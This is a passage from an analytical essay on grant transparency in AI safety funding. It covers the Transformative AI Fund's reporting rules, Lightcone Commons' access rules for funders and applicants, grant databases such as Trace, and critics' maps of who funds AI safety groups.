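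The waiver removes one conflict, because without it Habryka's organization would have earned money from a decision he helped make. But it covers only $100,000, while the commenter's worry applies to the whole $2 million. The managers could have addressed more of that worry by publishing who recommended each grant and how they knew the recipient. The LTFF did something like this in 2019, when Habryka disclosed his ties to CFAR.

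### The Transformative AI Fund's rules

The Transformative AI Fund opened on the day the Long-Term Future Fund closed. It makes early-stage grants, mostly for technical AI safety and AI governance. Lowe Lundin runs it full-time, and at its launch EA Funds was hiring a second person to work mainly on grants.

It calls itself "transparent by default" and has promised the following:

- It will list public grants in the EA Funds database.
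- It will publish regular reports, quarterly at first, with totals broken down by cause area, grant size, impact assessment and other categories.
- Each report will include "representative write-ups" of what it funded and why.
- It will leave a grant out of the database if it concludes, together with the grantee, that the work should stay private. It will still count the grant in the totals.

The last rule resembles the category totals that Fritz proposed in 2021. It is firmer than the version Bergal was willing to accept, because it mentions no opt-out for grantees. But Fritz wanted to know what the money was spent on, such as mental health support. A breakdown by cause area may not show that, because the fund could count therapy for an AI safety researcher as technical AI safety.

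The new fund also seems to allow less privacy. From late 2021, people could decline a public report from the LTFF without giving a reason. The new rule concerns work that should not be publicized, and the fund has to agree. That clearly covers research with dangerous details, but may not cover someone who doesn't want a future employer to see the grant. EA Funds has not said how strictly it will apply the rule.

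The totals could reveal more than the fund intends when they cover only a few grants. Suppose a quarterly report shows five governance grants worth $240,000, and the database lists four from the same quarter worth $200,000. Subtracting shows that the fund made one private governance grant of $40,000. This would be useful to a donor, but it could also help a colleague of the grantee guess where their income comes from.

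This could easily happen. With a seed grant of about $1 million and an average grant of, say, $50,000, the fund could make 20 grants before raising more money. If about 9 percent went unreported, as in the LTFF's last report, that would be about two grants. Most quarters would have one private grant or none, and no category would reach the minimum of five that a cautious statistician might want. Publishing one line a year for all private grants would protect people better, but donors would learn less, and later.

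In promising these writeups, EA Funds has committed to more than it may seem. It expects most of the new fund's grants to achieve little or nothing and a few to be worth far more than the rest, so a representative selection should consist mostly of disappointments. By contrast, none of the seven grants highlighted in the LTFF's 2024 report was a failure. EA Funds has not said how it will choose which grants to write up, but it could pick them at random, giving larger ones a greater chance.

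Lack of time is a weaker excuse for this fund than it was for the LTFF's part-time managers. At two hours per writeup, one person could explain all 20 grants in a 40-hour week, or in a month if the fund raised four times as much.

EA Funds promised the first quarterly report by the end of 2026 and asked people to judge the fund by its reports rather than its launch announcement. As of early December, EA Funds did not seem to have published the report, which was not yet due.

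Donors still got little warning about private grants. EA Funds' page for the new fund has a section on reasons not to donate, but it mentions only doubts about the importance of AI. Donors had complained about the same lack of warning on the old funds' pages.

### What Lightcone Commons shows, and to whom

Funders on Lightcone Commons can read all the applications and almost all the evaluations, along with recorded debates between evaluators, before they commit any money. Anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year may join after a call with Habryka, who wants to know that he can trust them to treat applicants' information as sensitive. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes this trust as the only restriction on taking part. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, was an evaluator in the first round.

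By default, every funder and evaluator can see each evaluator's ranking of projects. Evaluators can show their written reasons to everyone on the platform except applicants, or only to a few people they choose. They can also use a pseudonym, although Habryka expects funders to trust pseudonymous evaluators with less money.

The platform's pay should encourage evaluators to explain their reasoning, which the LTFF's managers did without pay in 2019. An evaluator gets 2 percent of the money that funders direct through them, and funders are more likely to follow someone whose reasoning they can read. An evaluator who directed $2 million would earn $40,000. A new evaluator needs at least 60 to 80 hours for the first round, so this could come to more than $500 an hour.

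But those explanations were open to everyone. People with $100,000 to give away can read the evaluations that helped decide where the LTFF's money went in its last year, even if they never gave to the fund, but a donor who gave it $500 that year cannot. Longview also distinguished between small and large donors, but it wrote a public report for the small ones.

Applicants have less control than they had at the LTFF. If R, the researcher who wants $40,000 to study deliberate falsehood in language models, had applied to the LTFF and allowed it to share the application with other funders, EA Funds would have passed it to Lightcone Commons, and R should have received an email about this. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*, funders, evaluators and people with a budget for quick grants can see an application by default. Any of them may show it to outsiders for advice, or say publicly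 that R applied.

If R gets the money, each funder may publish the grant, and each evaluator may publish their ranking, including R's project and how much it received. The rules don't let R refuse. R can only leave highly sensitive details out of the application and ask evaluators to get in touch for them. At the LTFF, R could have stayed out of the public record altogether, and R may not have expected to lose that option by agreeing to share an application with other funders.

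Funders can also stay anonymous. The tentative list for the first round had two anonymous donors, one giving at least $3 million and the other at least $2 million, together about a fifth of the roughly $24 million listed. Tallinn had offered $10 million on condition that others together gave the same amount. The other named funders were giving about $9.3 million, so on those figures the round needed some of the anonymous money to meet his condition.

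This is a practical argument for allowing anonymous funders, but the public can't check whether one of them has a stake in a funded project. Even Habryka told applicants that he knew little about these donors' giving.

By November 2026, Lightcone Commons had decided its first round and was inviting visitors to its home page to read a report on what it had funded. To see which grants the LTFF's last $2 million paid for, a donor needs to know each funder's share as well as the recipients and totals, because funders who like the same project split the cost in proportion to their budgets. If funders with a combined $20 million, including the LTFF's $2 million, all supported R, the LTFF would pay a tenth of the $40,000, or $4,000.

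### A recommendation that did not carry over

Parikh wanted the new team to build its own record. Giving What We Can likewise decided that it could not rely on its 2023 evaluation of the LTFF to judge the Transformative AI Fund, which has a new team and a somewhat different scope. It lists the fund on its donation platform but does not recommend it.

This is sensible, since much of the 2023 evaluation concerned how particular managers chose grants. EA Funds has agreed to an evaluation in early 2027, when the new fund should have made enough grants to examine. The LTFF's evaluators found its recorded reasoning not detailed enough, so the new team has good reason to write down its reasons for grants from the start, whether or not it publishes them.

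The decision also affects donors who let Giving What We Can choose where their money goes. Its Risks and Resilience Fund had split its money between the LTFF and Longview's public fund, and it will still do so with donations that arrived before October 2026. Some of the later donations may go to Longview's fund for nuclear weapons policy, depending on an evaluation due in December. The fund will hold the rest until the evaluations in early 2027 are finished. If none of the evaluators is good enough, Giving What We Can expects to choose grants itself, with advice from experts.

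Some donations will sit unspent for months, as they did at the LTFF in 2018. This time donors know why, roughly how long the delay will last and where they can give instead.

### Databases built from public grants

Other people can combine the grant records that funders publish. In 2026 Manifund released Trace, a database of AI safety grants, because its staff kept needing to know how much money someone had raised and when. According to *Announcing Trace*, the database covers $2.8 billion in more than 4,500 grants, made by over 700 funders to over 1,800 recipients since 2003.

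Trace draws on the EA Funds database, SFF's announcements, Longview's grants, American tax returns and about 20 other sources, some of which are recipients' own disclosures. As of late August 2026, Manifund listed Lightcone Commons as a source it planned to add. Visitors can download all the data and send in corrections.

AI assigns most of the topic labels in Manifund's database, and Manifund warns that they may be wrong. The database also includes funders that do not report their donations. For these, Manifund publishes its own best guesses of their totals and marks them as estimates.

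Omitting a large grant distorts such a database far more than omitting small private ones. Manifund's guide to funders notes that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has left a $160 million grant out of its public database. That grant equals almost 6 percent of the money in Trace. The 65 grants that the LTFF left unreported between January 2022 and March 2024 total about $1.9 million, or less than 0.1 percent of the money in Trace. Their omission matters little to someone studying where the field's money goes, but more to someone checking whether the LTFF's managers favored their friends.

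Trace also draws on grantmaking.ai, another public database, whose founders want to help smaller projects find money. In *We're building grantmaking.ai*, they complain that outsiders cannot tell whether a project already has enough money or will soon run out without another $30,000. A current list of names and amounts does much to solve this problem without anyone having to publish an opinion of the people involved.

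### Critics' maps

Opponents of AI safety groups also track who funds them. Fortune (2025) reported in November that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had called public distrust of AI manufactured. Sacks relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a tech culture researcher who has documented hundreds of groups that support strictly regulating advanced AI or halting its development. Weiss-Blatt traced much of their money to a few donors linked to effective altruism, including Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main funder of Open Philanthropy. By her count, they had put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing AI's risk to human survival. In October 2026 she published another map, with "Nearly $3 Billion" in its title.

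The critics have a reasonable case for disclosure. If ten groups asking lawmakers for the same rule all depend on one donor, lawmakers should know that before they treat them as ten independent voices. The argument applies best to organizations that try to change laws, and much less to a student with a stipend for studying language models.

However, Sacks's conclusion does not follow from the map. Shared funding shows that a few people pay for much of the work, but it does not show that the groups, let alone the public, would think differently without the money. Donors often choose organizations because they already agree with them. Total spending on studying or reducing the risk is also weak evidence of how much went to influencing public opinion.

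A fund's privacy policy has a limited effect on such maps, because American advocacy groups with charitable funding tend to appear in their funders' tax returns whatever the funders prefer. Those returns don't list individuals, so someone with a personal stipend would be visible mainly because the fund or the grantee had published it.

There is no good evidence that such people have asked for anonymity since politicians and their advisers started paying attention, though it would be natural for them to do so. The LTFF's published figures for unreported grants seem to stop in March 2024, well before Sacks's remarks. The share of grants that went unreported was already falling by that March.

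The managers' reasons for privacy don't settle the matter either. They described the wish not to be publicly tied to effective altruism as a concern of people early in their careers, though it could be partly political. Parikh's closing remarks about reputation concerned the risk to CEA and the movement, not to grantees. If the Transformative AI Fund reports its private grants separately each quarter, readers will at least be able to see whether the private share rises.
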